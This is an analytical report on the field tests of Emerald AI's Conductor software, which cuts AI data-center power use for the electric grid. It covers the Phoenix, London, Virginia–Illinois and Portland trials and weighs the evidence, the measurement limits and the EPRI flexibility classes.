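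Under the Fair policy, Flex 3 jobs slow down twice as much as Flex 2 jobs because their limit is twice as high. Each group uses 30 kW, so Flex 2 takes one third of the 25 kW cut, or about 8.3 kW, and Flex 3 takes two thirds, or about 16.7 kW. During the event, Flex 2 runs 28 percent slower and Flex 3 runs 56 percent slower. Averaged over six hours, the slowdowns are half as large.

| | Greedy | Fair |
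|---|---|---|
| Power cut from Flex 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power cut from Flex 2 | 0 | 8.3 kW |
| Power cut from Flex 3 | 25 kW | 16.7 kW |
| Throughput lost by Flex 2 over six hours (limit 25%) | 0 | 14% |
| Throughput lost by Flex 3 over six hours (limit 50%) | 50% for paused jobs, 0 for the rest | 28% |

If every job uses 5 kW, the Greedy policy disturbs five customers' jobs and the Fair policy disturbs twelve. But the Greedy policy leaves no room for a longer event. If the utility extended the event by half an hour, the paused jobs would lose 58 percent and break their limit, unless Conductor resumed them and slowed other jobs instead. With the Fair policy, the same cut could continue for about five hours and 20 minutes before any job reached its limit.

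Both simplifying assumptions about the chips make the Greedy policy look better in the example than it would be in practice. A moderate power cap usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power, so spreading mild caps over many jobs loses less work than stopping a few. Paused chips also keep drawing some electricity. Constantinescu and Atienza estimated the idle power of their 300-watt chips at 39 watts, or 13 percent. At that rate, to save 25 kW, Conductor would have to pause jobs using almost 29 kW, nearly all the Flex 3 work in the example.

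This fits what Colangelo and colleagues found in Phoenix. Pausing jobs under the Greedy policy affected the fewest jobs, while power capping under the Fair policy gave the best average throughput. They thought the best compromise was to mix capping and pausing under the Fair policy, and used that for the test during Salt River Project's peak.

In this example, the power a data center can offer to cut also depends on the period over which it measures throughput. If the limits apply over six hours, the cluster could cut as much as 45 kW for a three-hour event by pausing all its Flex 3 jobs and running its Flex 2 jobs at half speed. If they apply over only three hours, it could offer 25 percent of its Flex 2 power and 50 percent of its Flex 3 power, or 22.5 kW in total, which is too little to meet the utility's request. Colangelo and colleagues give the period as three to six hours, while Spieler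 gives six. A contract would have to define it more exactly, since the choice can double the flexibility a data center appears to have.

### From a command to a measured cut

The version of Conductor that ran in Phoenix was a central program written in Python. It wrote commands to a shared area of memory, which a small program on each eight-GPU server monitored for changes. When a new power cap appeared, the small program used Nvidia's standard management tool to set the limit on the server's chips. When a pause command appeared, the training software immediately saved a checkpoint and stopped. Conductor started and stopped jobs through the cluster's ordinary scheduling software. Nvidia now sells DSX Flex, a similar link between grid signals and chips that it developed with Emerald AI.

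Conductor then collects readings of the GPUs' power and the jobs' speed. The GPUs report their power every few seconds or faster, but these figures leave out the ordinary processors, network equipment and storage that share the racks. Suppose the GPUs use 80 kW of the example cluster's 100 kW. Cutting their power by 25 percent lowers the cluster's total by only 20 kW if everything else stays the same. Lowering the total by 25 kW requires cutting GPU power by about 31 percent.

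Meters on the racks measure total power, but in London they reported only every 20 seconds or every minute, which is slow when a request to cut power allows less than a minute. So Emerald AI built a model that estimates a rack's total power from the more frequent chip readings, and used the meter readings to train and check it. Smith says in NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* that the London test went further than the earlier American ones because it covered the processors and the total power of the computing equipment as well as the GPUs.

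These estimates let Conductor adjust the jobs' power use during an event. Suppose a job finishes at 6:10 p.m. and the scheduler replaces it with one that draws more power, raising the example cluster to 78 kW. Conductor can lower the caps on flexible jobs until the total is back at 75 kW. If another job then ends and the total falls to 70 kW, it can raise some caps so that the remaining jobs regain some speed. At 8:15 it begins to raise the caps and restart paused jobs, in steps small enough to keep to the ramp.

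Correction works only while the cluster still has flexible work. Sivaram told Cleaning Up that for part of one London run, the cluster had only high-priority jobs. The grid partners still wanted the cut, so one of about 13 high-priority jobs had to slow down and finished the run at roughly 96 percent of its normal performance. In such a case, he said, the software has to miss either the power cut promised to the grid or the performance promised to a customer. A commercial contract would need to state which promise comes first, and a utility that has connected the site without reinforcing its substation will insist on the power cut.

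### Batteries and generators

On-site equipment can avoid that conflict. If a battery supplies some of the data center's power, the site draws less from the grid while its chips run at full speed. SiliconANGLE describes the current Conductor as software that coordinates the scheduling of AI jobs with on-site batteries and power generation. This product is broader than the one in the Phoenix paper, which presented working without batteries as an advantage because they cost money and complicate operations.

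In the example, a cut of 25 kW for three hours amounts to 75 kilowatt-hours. A 30-kilowatt-hour battery could cover 10 kW of the cut for all three hours, and Conductor would cut the other 15 kW from the jobs. Alternatively, the battery could cover the full 25 kW for 72 minutes. The operator could also save it for sudden requests, using it to cover the cut for the minute or two that large training jobs might need to save their checkpoints. Two minutes at 25 kW would use less than one kilowatt-hour.

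Computing jobs and batteries complement each other because they have different limits. A battery responds almost instantly and doesn't slow anyone's work, but it usually empties within two to four hours and then has to recharge. Flexible jobs can run slowly for much longer if their owners agree. A generator can run for as long as it has fuel, but it pollutes, and local air-quality rules may limit its hours. Sivaram told Blum that Emerald AI combines whatever resources a site has in order to give the grid "a very precise response."

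Smith said National Grid is happy with either software or batteries. The alliance that Emerald AI helped launch takes the same view and, according to Parker, wants rules based on measurable performance, such as how fast a site responds and for how long. Controlling jobs is therefore worthwhile where slowing some computing is cheaper than buying another battery.

### What changing jobs can't do

A utility cares about the cut at the data center's main meter, which also measures the power used for cooling. Suppose the example cluster needs 20 kW of cooling, bringing the site's total to 120 kW. If the computers use 25 kW less but the cooling load doesn't change, the site's demand falls by only 21 percent. In practice, cooling needs fall somewhat when chips produce less heat, but pumps and fans have minimum speeds, which limit how far their power use can fall.

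When control software ignores this effect, computing centers cooled with warm water typically fall 4 to 7 percentage points short of the promised cut, according to Constantinescu and Atienza. In their simulations, using a model of the cooling system brought the cut at the meter to within about one point of the promised amount. Conductor would need something similar at a large site. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius write that Conductor can take cooling limits into account, but that a site of nearly 100 megawatts is more complicated than the London cluster because power, airflow and cooling have to be coordinated across thousands of chips.

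The chips in a large training run work in step, so when they all stop calculating to save a checkpoint, the site's power use can drop sharply within milliseconds. Sivaram said on Cleaning Up that such fast changes need different solutions, and that he founded Emerald AI mainly to deal with cuts lasting minutes or hours.

The chips could respond faster than Conductor has so far needed. To get reliable responses in about a tenth of a second, Constantinescu and Atienza bypassed their main control software with a small program that only reacted to grid signals. When they sent the same signals through ordinary Python software, the slowest 1 percent of responses took more than a quarter of a second, partly because Python sometimes pauses to free memory. That delay is harmless when a utility allows 15 minutes, but it could matter in markets that pay customers to steady the grid within a fraction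 of a second.

Data centers also have to stay connected when the grid's voltage dips briefly, for instance after lightning hits a line. If many switched to backup power at once, the sudden loss of demand could disrupt the grid. Parker lists this requirement, known as ride-through, among the obligations the alliance wants to settle before a site connects. Meeting it depends on the settings of power supplies and backup systems, which react long before a scheduler could pause a job.

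## What did the first field test, in Phoenix, show?

Emerald AI ran its first field test in Phoenix, Arizona, in spring 2025, on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center. On two days, during peak demand on the local grid, Conductor cut the chips' power by 25 percent for three hours, and no job slowed by more than its flexibility tier allowed. This is good evidence that software can hold a small, busy cluster to a power target, but the conditions were easier than those a utility has to plan for.

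The test was part of DCFlex, EPRI's program on data center flexibility. *Data Centers as Flexible Grid Assets*, an EPRI presentation (Sweeney, 2025), lists three sites the program had confirmed by September 2025, out of 13 proposals: Phoenix, a Google data center in North Carolina and a site in Paris. Phoenix was the first to report results.

### The cluster and its jobs

The 256 chips were in 32 servers of eight each. Emerald AI and Databricks, whose platform managed the jobs, put together four mixes of work, which Colangelo and colleagues call ensembles. All the jobs used public models and data. The team trained two MPT models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on a collection of web text. It also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and ran inference on it.

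The table shows how many of the 32 servers each ensemble gave to each tier. The last column is calculated from those numbers, assuming that every server draws the same power and that Conductor makes no changes to Flex 0 jobs, which are not allowed to slow down.

| Ensemble | Training / inference | Flex 0 | Flex 1 | Flex 2 | Flex 3 | Power cut needed from the flexible servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
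| 1 | 80% / 20% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 31% |
| 2 | 50% / 50% | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 44% |
| 3 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 25% |
| 4 | 90% / 10% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 29% |

In Ensemble 2, Conductor couldn't adjust the power use of 14 of the 32 servers. A 25 percent cut to the whole cluster, equal to the power of eight servers, therefore required a 44 percent cut to the other 18.

This was close to the largest power cut Ensemble 2 could make. Halving the power of the Flex 3 jobs and cutting that of the Flex 2 jobs by a quarter would save exactly eight servers' worth. If speed fell in proportion to power, both groups would be running at the limit of their allowed slowdown for the whole event. In practice, a slightly larger cut was possible, because moderate power caps reduce speed by less than they reduce power. By the same calculation, the other three ensembles could have cut between 35 and 38 percent.

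These figures apply the tier limits to only the three hours of the event. If the limits apply to a six-hour average instead, every ensemble could cut twice as much, and the target looks fairly easy. In Ensembles 1 and 2, a single training job occupied eight servers, a quarter of the cluster. Under a six-hour average, Flex 3 would permit pausing that job for three hours, which would have delivered nearly the whole cut, short only by the power that idle chips still draw.

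The labels given to jobs strongly affected how much power the flexible servers had to cut. Ensembles 2 and 3 were both about half training and half inference, but the team allowed none of the inference to slow down in Ensemble 2 and all of it to slow down in Ensemble 3. The required cut fell from 44 to 25 percent, mostly because of that change.

### Two peaks and a reenactment

Phoenix's two large electric utilities each had their own event, Arizona Public Service on May 1, 2025, and Salt River Project on May 3. On both days, the cluster had to use 25 percent less than its average load for three hours around the peak. It had 15 minutes to reduce its load and 15 minutes to return to normal, and it had to stay below its earlier level afterward.

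Conductor met these conditions both times using different controls, so the result doesn't depend on a single method. For Arizona Public Service, it paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips, without changing any chip's power limit. For Salt River Project, it combined power caps with pausing. All 32 servers had work assigned, so the cut in power had to come from slowing or stopping computation, not from switching off idle machines.

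Colangelo and colleagues don't state in their text which ensemble ran on these two days, so it's hard to tell how demanding the events were. Spieler shows a chart of the May 3 results by tier, with a caption that explains Flex 1, Flex 2 and Flex 3. Only Ensemble 3 had any Flex 1 jobs, so the cluster may have been running that mix, the only one in which every job could slow down. But the caption may simply be explaining the labels.

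Both reductions in power coincided with actual peaks in demand. On May 3, demand on Salt River Project's system peaked at 6 p.m., and Amperon's records later showed that the cluster had reduced its power during the peak hours. However, these were the peaks of two spring days. Phoenix normally uses the most electricity in July or August, when air conditioners and data centers' own cooling systems work hardest.

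The team also chose the hours itself, by following the grid's load and predicting when it would next peak. Emerald AI's *NASEO-NARUC Webinar* (2025), a set of slides for state energy officials and utility regulators, left "a full telemetry link to the utility" to future demonstrations. The Phoenix test therefore showed that a cluster can carry out a planned cut, but it offers much less evidence about how one would respond to an unannounced order from a control room.

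On May 3, the cluster reduced its consumption over 15 minutes, as the utilities had asked, although Nvidia later wrote in a summary of the test that it did so "immediately."

In the test most like an emergency, the team reenacted one from August 2020, when a power plant in California failed during extreme weather and the state's grid operator called on its reserves. Conductor cut the cluster's power by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent, and the measured power followed the intended profile. The published graph averages power over five-minute windows, so it would not show a brief overshoot between the two steps. Colangelo and colleagues don't say how much notice the software had.

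### The 33 experiments

Besides these three events, the team ran 33 experiments to compare ways of sharing the slowdown among jobs. Each lasted three to six hours, and together they included 212 jobs. Every experiment met its power target, and no job exceeded its tier's limit. The Simulator's predictions were off by 4.52 percent of average power, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

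The 212 jobs seem to have been the same 26 jobs, each run about eight times. Three of the four ensembles contained six jobs and the fourth contained eight, and each ensemble ran for the whole length of an experiment. Twenty-six runs with six jobs and seven runs with eight add up to exactly 212. Rerunning the same jobs is a sensible way to compare policies because it keeps everything else the same, but it tests the software more narrowly than the total suggests, since little was new to the software after the first few runs.

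Thirty-three successes are also too few to establish the reliability a utility needs. Software that failed one time in 20 would get through 33 independent experiments without a failure about 18 percent of the time. A planner who decides against reinforcing a substation would want a failure rate far below one in 20.

Colangelo and colleagues write that Conductor met the utilities' requirements "precisely", but they don't say how far above the target power use could be and still count as a success. Predictions were typically off by 4.5 percent, so the size of that margin could decide whether a run passed.

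Zero performance violations means that each job stayed within its allowed slowdown, which for Flex 3 was as much as half its throughput. Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center* describes the allowances as 10, 25 or 50 percent longer processing times, which makes them sound worse than they are for long jobs. A week-long training run that loses half its throughput for six hours finishes about three hours late, a delay of less than 2 percent. The same allowance could seriously inconvenience someone who needs a fine-tuning job finished by the end of the afternoon.

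### How much power this was

At 400 watts each, 256 chips draw about 102 kilowatts, so a 25 percent cut is at most about 26 kilowatts. The real cut was probably somewhat smaller, because chips rarely all run at their full rating. ERCOT's estimate works out to 4 kilowatts per home, so the cluster freed enough power for about six homes. Over three hours, it saved roughly 77 kilowatt-hours.

Some coverage makes the test sound bigger than it was. Latitude Media reported that "the data center" cut its power consumption by 25 percent, but the cut applied only to this one cluster. Coskun said the work moved demand response "from simulations and small-scale prototypes into operational reality", according to *AI data centers could stabilize the power grid* (2026), a news article about the test. The test did take place in a commercial data center, on hardware that cloud customers use, but it was small.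 EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* contrasts "kilowatt-level pilots" with the nearly 100 megawatts planned at Aurora. At about 96 megawatts, Aurora would be more than 900 times the size of the Phoenix cluster.

A larger site may be easier to control in some respects. With hundreds of jobs running, prediction errors partly cancel out and the software has many more combinations to choose from, whereas one wrong prediction can throw off a whole cluster running only six or eight jobs. But other problems appear only at full size, especially in cooling and in distributing power around a large building. Colangelo and colleagues write that larger deployments with measurements from the full data center are needed to understand the effects on the grid.

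### What the power readings covered

The team read the power from the GPUs themselves, so the 25 percent cut excludes the cooling and other computing equipment, whose power a utility also meters. In the example cluster from the previous section, a 25 percent cut in GPU power alone would lower the site's total by about 17 percent.

The Phoenix result still holds, since the utilities had asked for a reduction in the cluster's power and got one. But a site that promised a 25 percent reduction at the meter would use up its jobs' allowances faster, and Ensemble 2 would have had very little allowance left.

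In Phoenix, Emerald AI collected the power readings itself and measured the jobs' speed with its own scripts, although Sweeney lists independent measurement and verification, with high-resolution metering, among the features of DCFlex demonstrations. Oracle's separate power readings could have served as a check, but Colangelo and colleagues don't report a comparison between the two sets. The paper's co-authors from EPRI and Salt River Project may well have looked at the data, but a separate meter on the racks would have been better evidence and fairly cheap to add.

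### Prepared jobs and chosen tiers

The team profiled every job in advance. It also kept the set of jobs the same throughout each experiment, so Conductor didn't have to handle new jobs during an event.

The team also decided how flexible each job was, setting the tiers in consultation with its partners, based on what they considered typical for each type of work. Spieler quotes one partner, Jonathan Frankle of Databricks, who is also an investor in Emerald AI, as saying that often only "a small percentage of jobs are truly non-preemptible", meaning they can't be interrupted. Frankle is in a good position to know, and his claim is plausible for training and batch work. But the test can't confirm it, because the jobs were stand-ins, with no customers to choose a tier, accept a discount for it, or complain when a run finished late.

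Conductor can find a power cut that stays within a given set of tiers. The Phoenix test didn't establish whether real customers would accept tiers loose enough to make that cut possible.

Conductor didn't modify the Flex 0 jobs, which Colangelo and colleagues describe as work such as real-time inference and model serving. These jobs performed well during the events, which shows that the software can slow some jobs on a shared cluster without disturbing others. Whether a data center filled with live inference could cut its power remains untested. If Flex 0 jobs had filled 24 of the 32 servers, Conductor would have had to stop all work on the other eight, and the cut would still have fallen slightly short of 25 percent because idle chips draw power. The researchers suggest moving such work to other locations, which they did not try in Phoenix.

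### The *Nature Energy* version

The team released its results as a preprint in July 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Energy* in 2026 (volume 11, pages 254–261). The main figures did not change. *AI data centers could stabilize the power grid*, which covers the journal version, gives the same 256 chips and 25 percent reduction over three hours. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026), a later paper on shifting batch work, also cites a 25 percent cut for three hours.

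Latitude Media's *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*, a company press release, calls the Phoenix paper "the first peer-reviewed evidence of AI power flexibility". That is reasonable if it means a field test in which GPUs running AI jobs responded to a grid's peaks, but too strong if it means data centers in general. The paper itself cites a 2023 journal article in which Google researchers showed that data centers could lower their carbon emissions by giving flexible jobs fewer computing resources at certain times.

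### What grid planners still wanted

Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on emerging technologies and co-wrote the paper, told Latitude Media that the main advance was cutting power use significantly without stopping the whole workload. She said large customers had long resisted demand response, partly because in the past it could mean going entirely offline. Data center owners might be more willing to slow some training runs for an evening.

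Planners also have to prepare for worse days, and Ratnayake said some remained hesitant and wanted "more real, concrete field data" on whether a data center could go offline completely. The Phoenix test couldn't provide that data because DCFlex had access only to the computing jobs, not the cooling system or backup power. She hoped to find at least two sites where the program could test all three together, so that the building would draw nothing from the grid while its computers kept working.

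The demand for a full shutdown has some justification. Spieler notes that Texas has passed a law requiring data centers to reduce their consumption or disconnect when utilities ask them to during emergencies. Sivaram answers that a data center that can cut its power quickly might avoid disconnection. This may be true in a mild emergency, but if the shortage exceeds the power that flexible jobs can free up, utilities will still have to disconnect some customers.

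The Phoenix test also differed from an emergency in how much notice the data center had. According to Ratnayake, peak events come with 24 hours' warning. She named emergency periods as the next thing to test there, even though the team had already done its California reenactment. EPRI's *Flexible Data Center Design* (2026) has since sorted flexible data centers into five classes. Class A, the least demanding, covers rare events, about 1 percent of the year, that come with a day's notice and last less than five hours. More demanding classes require a data center to respond often, to keep its power down for a day or longer, or to act within minutes. The presentation doesn't assign the Phoenix test to a class, but the May events fit Class A best.

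## What did the later tests in London, Virginia and Illinois add?

Emerald AI completed four more tests between the Phoenix trial and March 2026. The most informative took place in London in December 2025. There, National Grid and EPRI sent requests to cut power at times they chose, some without warning, and Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would be running. Another test moved inference work from Virginia to Illinois. The other two, in Chicago and near Portland, Oregon, have no published data.

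### The London cluster and its jobs

Nebius provided 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in three racks at its new London data center. The cluster drew about 130 kilowatts, more than the chips in the Phoenix cluster drew, even though Phoenix had more than twice as many chips.

Emerald AI and Nebius picked several open models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A scheduler chose jobs from this list at random whenever chips became free. Some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so the cluster's power use fluctuated even when nobody had asked for a cut. Conductor had no advance information about the schedule, whereas in Phoenix it had information about every job beforehand.

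The jobs were still less varied than those of a commercial cloud. Because there were so few models on the list, Conductor probably handled each type of job many times in five days and could reuse what it had learned.

The London test also used jobs that could wait. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius list only fine-tuning and similar training work. Williams and colleagues add batch inference, but neither account includes live inference. A Green Software Foundation policy review, cited in The Next Web's *Emerald AI raises $150mn at a $1.05bn valuation* (2026), found that most demonstrations in this field favored work that was easy to defer, and the London test fits that pattern.

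National Grid called the trial "live". The requests were live, but according to EPRI, the partners took the cluster out of production for the tests, so no paying customer was waiting for a job that ran slowly.

### 22 events, not 200

National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, or dispatch events, over the five days. These contained more than 200 power targets, because one event can include several in turn. The cluster met every target and stayed within the limits on how fast its power could change.

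Many accounts confuse the two numbers. National Grid's announcement of the results, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, refers to more than 200 simulated "grid events". Adshead repeated this in *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling*, as did Nvidia in a case study. Nvidia's blog post on the trial has the correct figures.

Most of the 200 targets may have come from a single experiment, in which the cluster followed a signal that changed every five minutes. At 12 targets an hour, such a signal would produce 200 in less than 17 hours.

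The distinction matters because meeting one target makes meeting the next one in the same event more likely. Software that failed one time in 20 would complete 22 independent events without a failure about 32 percent of the time, but it would complete 200 without a failure only about once in 28,000 attempts. As in Phoenix, a perfect record over so few events doesn't establish the reliability a utility needs. The partners also don't say in their text how far the cluster could stray from a target and still comply.

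### Football and lightning

When a popular broadcast in Britain reaches a break, millions of people switch on their kettles at once, causing a surge in electricity demand called TV pickup. During England's match against Germany in the Euro 2020 football tournament, demand jumped by about 1 gigawatt at half-time and 1.6 gigawatts at full-time, according to Emerald AI. Grid operators normally cover such surges with pumped-storage hydropower.

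The partners replayed that evening's demand curve. The cluster cut its power by 35 percent for 30 minutes around half-time and by 25 percent for an hour at the end of the match, while high-priority jobs ran at close to their normal speed. This was a useful test of precise timing, but it was easy to prepare for because broadcasters publish their schedules in advance. The 35 percent cut was also only about 45 kilowatts, and covering a 1-gigawatt surge the same way would take almost 2.9 gigawatts of equally flexible data centers.

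The second, harder scenario was based on a power failure in Britain on August 9, 2019. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas plant stopped supplying 1.38 gigawatts within seconds. The grid's frequency, which should stay near 50 hertz, fell to 48.8 hertz even though operators had used all their automatic reserves. Protection systems then disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

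National Grid and EPRI sent the cluster a surprise request modeled on that event, with no time to ramp down. The cluster cut its power by 30 percent within 40 seconds. In a separate surprise test, it cut its power by 40 percent in about a minute.

The published times for these sudden cuts differ slightly. The partners' London report gives under 30 seconds and 70 seconds for two of them, while Emerald AI's later presentation gives under 40 and under 80. *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (EPRI Journal, 2026) says the cluster made cuts of up to 40 percent in under a minute, which seems slightly overstated. Any timing finer than the rack meters' 20-second readings relies on Emerald AI's own estimates.

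Williams and colleagues compare the 40-second response to some reserve and emergency demand response programs. That is a better comparison than the partners' one to industrial battery storage, because a battery can respond in well under a second. In an event like the one in 2019, a data center that took 40 seconds to respond would probably be too late for the first drop in frequency, but it could still help the grid recover and take over from batteries before they ran down.

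### Repeated and longer cuts

In the test that most resembled normal grid operation, National Grid and EPRI sent four requests within about ten hours. Emerald AI didn't know their timing, size or length beforehand, whereas in Phoenix the team had chosen the hours itself. The first two requests were for immediate cuts of 30 and 40 percent. The other two were for cuts of 35 and 30 percent, held for two to three hours each. The cluster met all four while jobs kept starting and finishing.

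Other requests were for cuts of 10 to 40 percent lasting between two and ten hours, to imitate problems such as a long spell with little wind. National Grid's announcement mentions both "up to 40%" and "up to 10 hours", but the ten-hour run was a cut of only 10 percent, or about 13 kilowatts. During that run, the top-priority jobs kept an average of 98.8 percent of their normal throughput. This is a good result, but a modest cut leaves plenty of room to protect important jobs by slowing the others. In their text, the partners don't give this average for the deeper cuts or say how much throughput the lower-priority jobs lost.

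National Grid expects Britain to have more than 6 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Based on the trial, it says the technology could let them free up more than 2 gigawatts for the grid when needed. That assumes data centers across the country can cut their power use by about a third. The London cluster made such a cut while running jobs that could wait, but many of Britain's data centers will serve people who want an answer immediately.

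### Following the grid's carbon emissions

The cluster also adjusted its power use every five minutes according to the carbon intensity of British electricity, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit generated. It used less power when carbon intensity was high and more when it was low. EPRI reports that this cut the cluster's emissions by more than 10 percent during the test.

The experiment shows that Conductor can follow a signal that keeps changing. The emissions figure is harder to interpret, because EPRI's summary doesn't separate the effect of using less electricity from the effect of changing when it is used. A cluster that used 10 percent less electricity all day would also emit about 10 percent less, but it would have to make up the lost work later.

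Another problem is that the partners derived the signal from the mix of power plants running at the time, so it reflects the average emissions of all the plants. The emissions a data center avoids by using less power depend on which plant then produces less, and that may be a gas plant even in a windy hour. The Green Software Foundation review cited by The Next Web found that moving computing to cheaper off-peak hours can raise emissions where fossil fuels supply the extra power.

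### How EPRI classifies flexibility

EPRI designed the London requests around a classification called Flex MOSAIC, which it published in March 2026. Irene Danti Lopez, who leads the work, told EPRI Journal that utilities and data centers had been repeating the same exchange without progress. The utility would ask what flexibility the data center could offer, and the data center would ask in return what the utility needed.

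The framework gives them five classes to choose from. The figures below come from *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* (Rahkonen, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization.

| Class | Minimum notice | Length of a cut | Use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Critical peaking | 1 day | Up to 5 hours | About 1% (88 hours) |
| B: Peaking | 1 day | Up to 5 hours | Up to 5% (438 hours) |
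| C: Prolonged | 1 day | More than 24 hours | Up to 10% (876 hours) |
| D: Fast | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | Up to 8% (701 hours) |
| E: Fully grid responsive | 5 minutes | More than 24 hours | More than 30% (over 2,600 hours) |

Classes C and D each include the requirements of A and B, and Class E includes all the others.

The London cluster responded faster than Class D requires, since some requests came with no notice. Its ten-hour run was twice as long as Classes A and B require but much shorter than Class C requires. The last column is the hardest to test. At 701 hours a year, a Class D data center might have to make a two-hour cut almost every day. A five-day trial could show that the software can do this, but not that customers would accept it all year.

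The classes also don't specify how deep the cut will be, which a planner needs to know. Rahkonen writes that EPRI has so far given little guidance on this or on how quickly power should fall and rise. According to an online tool from EPRI, a data center can qualify for Class A if it can cut 20 percent of its load by adjusting its computing, so a utility that needs a 50 percent cut would have to specify that amount as well as the class.

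The London tests aren't an independent check on the framework either, because EPRI used the framework to design them and then used the results to develop it further. Flex MOSAIC is voluntary, and EPRI planned to publish the final version by October 2026. According to EPRI Journal, utilities will also need a way to verify that a site can do what its class requires, and controls to start the cut in power use.

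### Moving inference from Ashburn to Chicago

Emerald AI tested shifting inference work between two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 Nvidia H100 chips, drew about 60 kilowatts and ran a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters.

The team capped every Ashburn chip at 375 watts, a little over half of Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the server version of the H100. Power fell over 15 minutes and stayed down for three hours. As requests moved to Chicago, the cluster there drew 3.1 kilowatts more than normal, an increase of about 5 percent.

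The delay of about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn lasted as long as the power reduction. In Chicago, the wait for the first token rose only briefly, until the system brought more chips into use. Adshead quotes Sivaram as giving 10 milliseconds for the move between the two Oracle sites, though Sivaram may have meant the time a request takes to travel between the cities.

Besides delaying the first token, a capped chip may write the rest of the answer more slowly. In a long reply, that could matter more than 30 milliseconds at the start. Williams and colleagues say they evaluated the total time per request, but their text gives a result only for the first token. The text also states how much power use rose in Chicago, but the size of the drop in Ashburn, which would matter most to a utility in Virginia, appears only on a chart.

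The test used real chips and routing, but AIPerf, a benchmarking tool from Nvidia, generated the requests rather than users. Williams and colleagues explain this later in their paper, after writing that the test moved 10 percent of "live inference traffic" out of Virginia. They also held the load on both clusters constant. Real traffic rises and falls, and a busy hour in Virginia is often busy in Illinois too, which would leave Chicago less spare capacity for Virginia's requests.

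The test also moved demand only within one regional grid. It shifted work from Ashburn to Chicago during a winter peak in the territory of Dominion, the utility that serves Ashburn. PJM operates the grid for both Dominion and Chicago's utility, ComEd. Relieving a shortage across the whole PJM region would require moving work outside it, to Texas for example, which the team did not try.

### Chicago and Portland

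The two tests without published data sound at least as demanding. BeBeez's *In perfect harmony* (2026), a repost of an article from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, gives Sivaram's account of an earlier test in Chicago. Conductor had to manage random jobs without any prior information about them, and some crashed partway through, but he says the cluster still stayed below its power target. If so, Emerald AI had dealt with unfamiliar jobs before it went to London. He doesn't say how much power use fell, how long the reduction lasted or how much the jobs slowed.

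The Portland test took place in Hillsboro, a suburb of the city, on 144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The utility Portland General Electric sent the requests. According to the company press release carried by Latitude Media, the cluster did the following:

- It cut its power by 20 percent in response to freezing rain, when people use more heating.
- It cut its power by at least 25 percent for more than six hours on three days in a row, in a reenactment of the June 2021 heat wave.
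- It responded to an emergency lasting 24 hours.
- It reduced its load in response to electricity prices from the California market.

These scenarios go beyond any tested in London. A heat wave can strain a grid for days, and software that works for one evening may run out of jobs to delay by the third day. The 24-hour emergency also comes close to what Class C requires. But the press release doesn't include the size of that power reduction or any measurements of how the jobs performed in any scenario. It describes the jobs as realistic and defined by Nvidia, whereas Emerald AI called them "real workloads" in its June 2026 presentation.

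According to the press release, Portland was also the largest joint demonstration by Emerald AI and Nvidia. Phoenix had more chips, but Portland's newer chips each use much more power. If each drew as much as those in London, the Portland cluster used about 195 kilowatts, which would make the demonstration the largest by power.

### Five tests or six?

Emerald AI's presentation numbers the completed demonstrations from one to five:

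| Test | Date | Chips | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phoenix | May 2025 | 256 A100 | Yes, in a peer-reviewed paper |
| 2. Chicago | By October 2025 | 80 H100 | No |
| 3. London | December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra | Yes, in a report and a technical paper |
| 4. Ashburn–Chicago | Winter 2025–26 | 160 H100 | Yes, in the same technical paper |
| 5. Portland | By March 2026 | 144 GB300 | No |

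The October date for Chicago is an inference from S&P Global (2025), which reported on October 30 that two field trials were complete and that the next step was a test that would move work between sites. The 80 chips in the second test may be the same ones later used in the Chicago half of the fourth test.

The presentation lists a 40 percent cut in power use for the Phoenix test, but the published figure for the test's peak events is 25 percent. The presentation doesn't count an earlier experiment on 36 servers, which together drew 12 kilowatts. In slides for the Texas grid operator, Emerald AI (2025) credits that work to a 2024 paper by Coskun and colleagues. The servers followed a signal that PJM updates every four seconds, far more often than any signal in the later field tests.

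Other counts of the demonstrations are less clear. The March 2026 press release mentions five but describes only four, leaving out the Chicago test. Nvidia's blog post on the London test counted four. The Next Web still counted five on August 25, 2026, and on September 16 Sivaram wrote that Emerald AI and Nvidia had completed six.

He doesn't name them. The sixth can't be Aurora, which is number six in Emerald AI's presentation, because he writes in the same article that the site hasn't been turned on yet. The most likely candidate is the pilot at Nvidia's data center in Santa Clara, California. He may instead have counted Virginia and Illinois separately, or included a test the company hasn't announced. Outsiders can examine measurements from only three of the tests.

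### What none of the tests covered

The later published tests added surprise requests, unfamiliar job schedules, faster and longer cuts in power use than in Phoenix, and a way to handle inference. Their measurements were also better, because Nebius and Oracle supplied readings from meters on the racks. But all three published tests measured only the computing equipment, not a whole building.

Cooling is the largest load that the rack measurements leave out. EPRI's *Flex MOSAIC* page puts it at 30 to 40 percent of a data center's load, although newer buildings often need less. If cooling made up 35 percent of the load and didn't change, London's 40 percent cut at the racks would be only a 26 percent cut at the main meter. The gap would be widest during sudden cuts, the impressive part of the London test, because cooling falls only after a delay.

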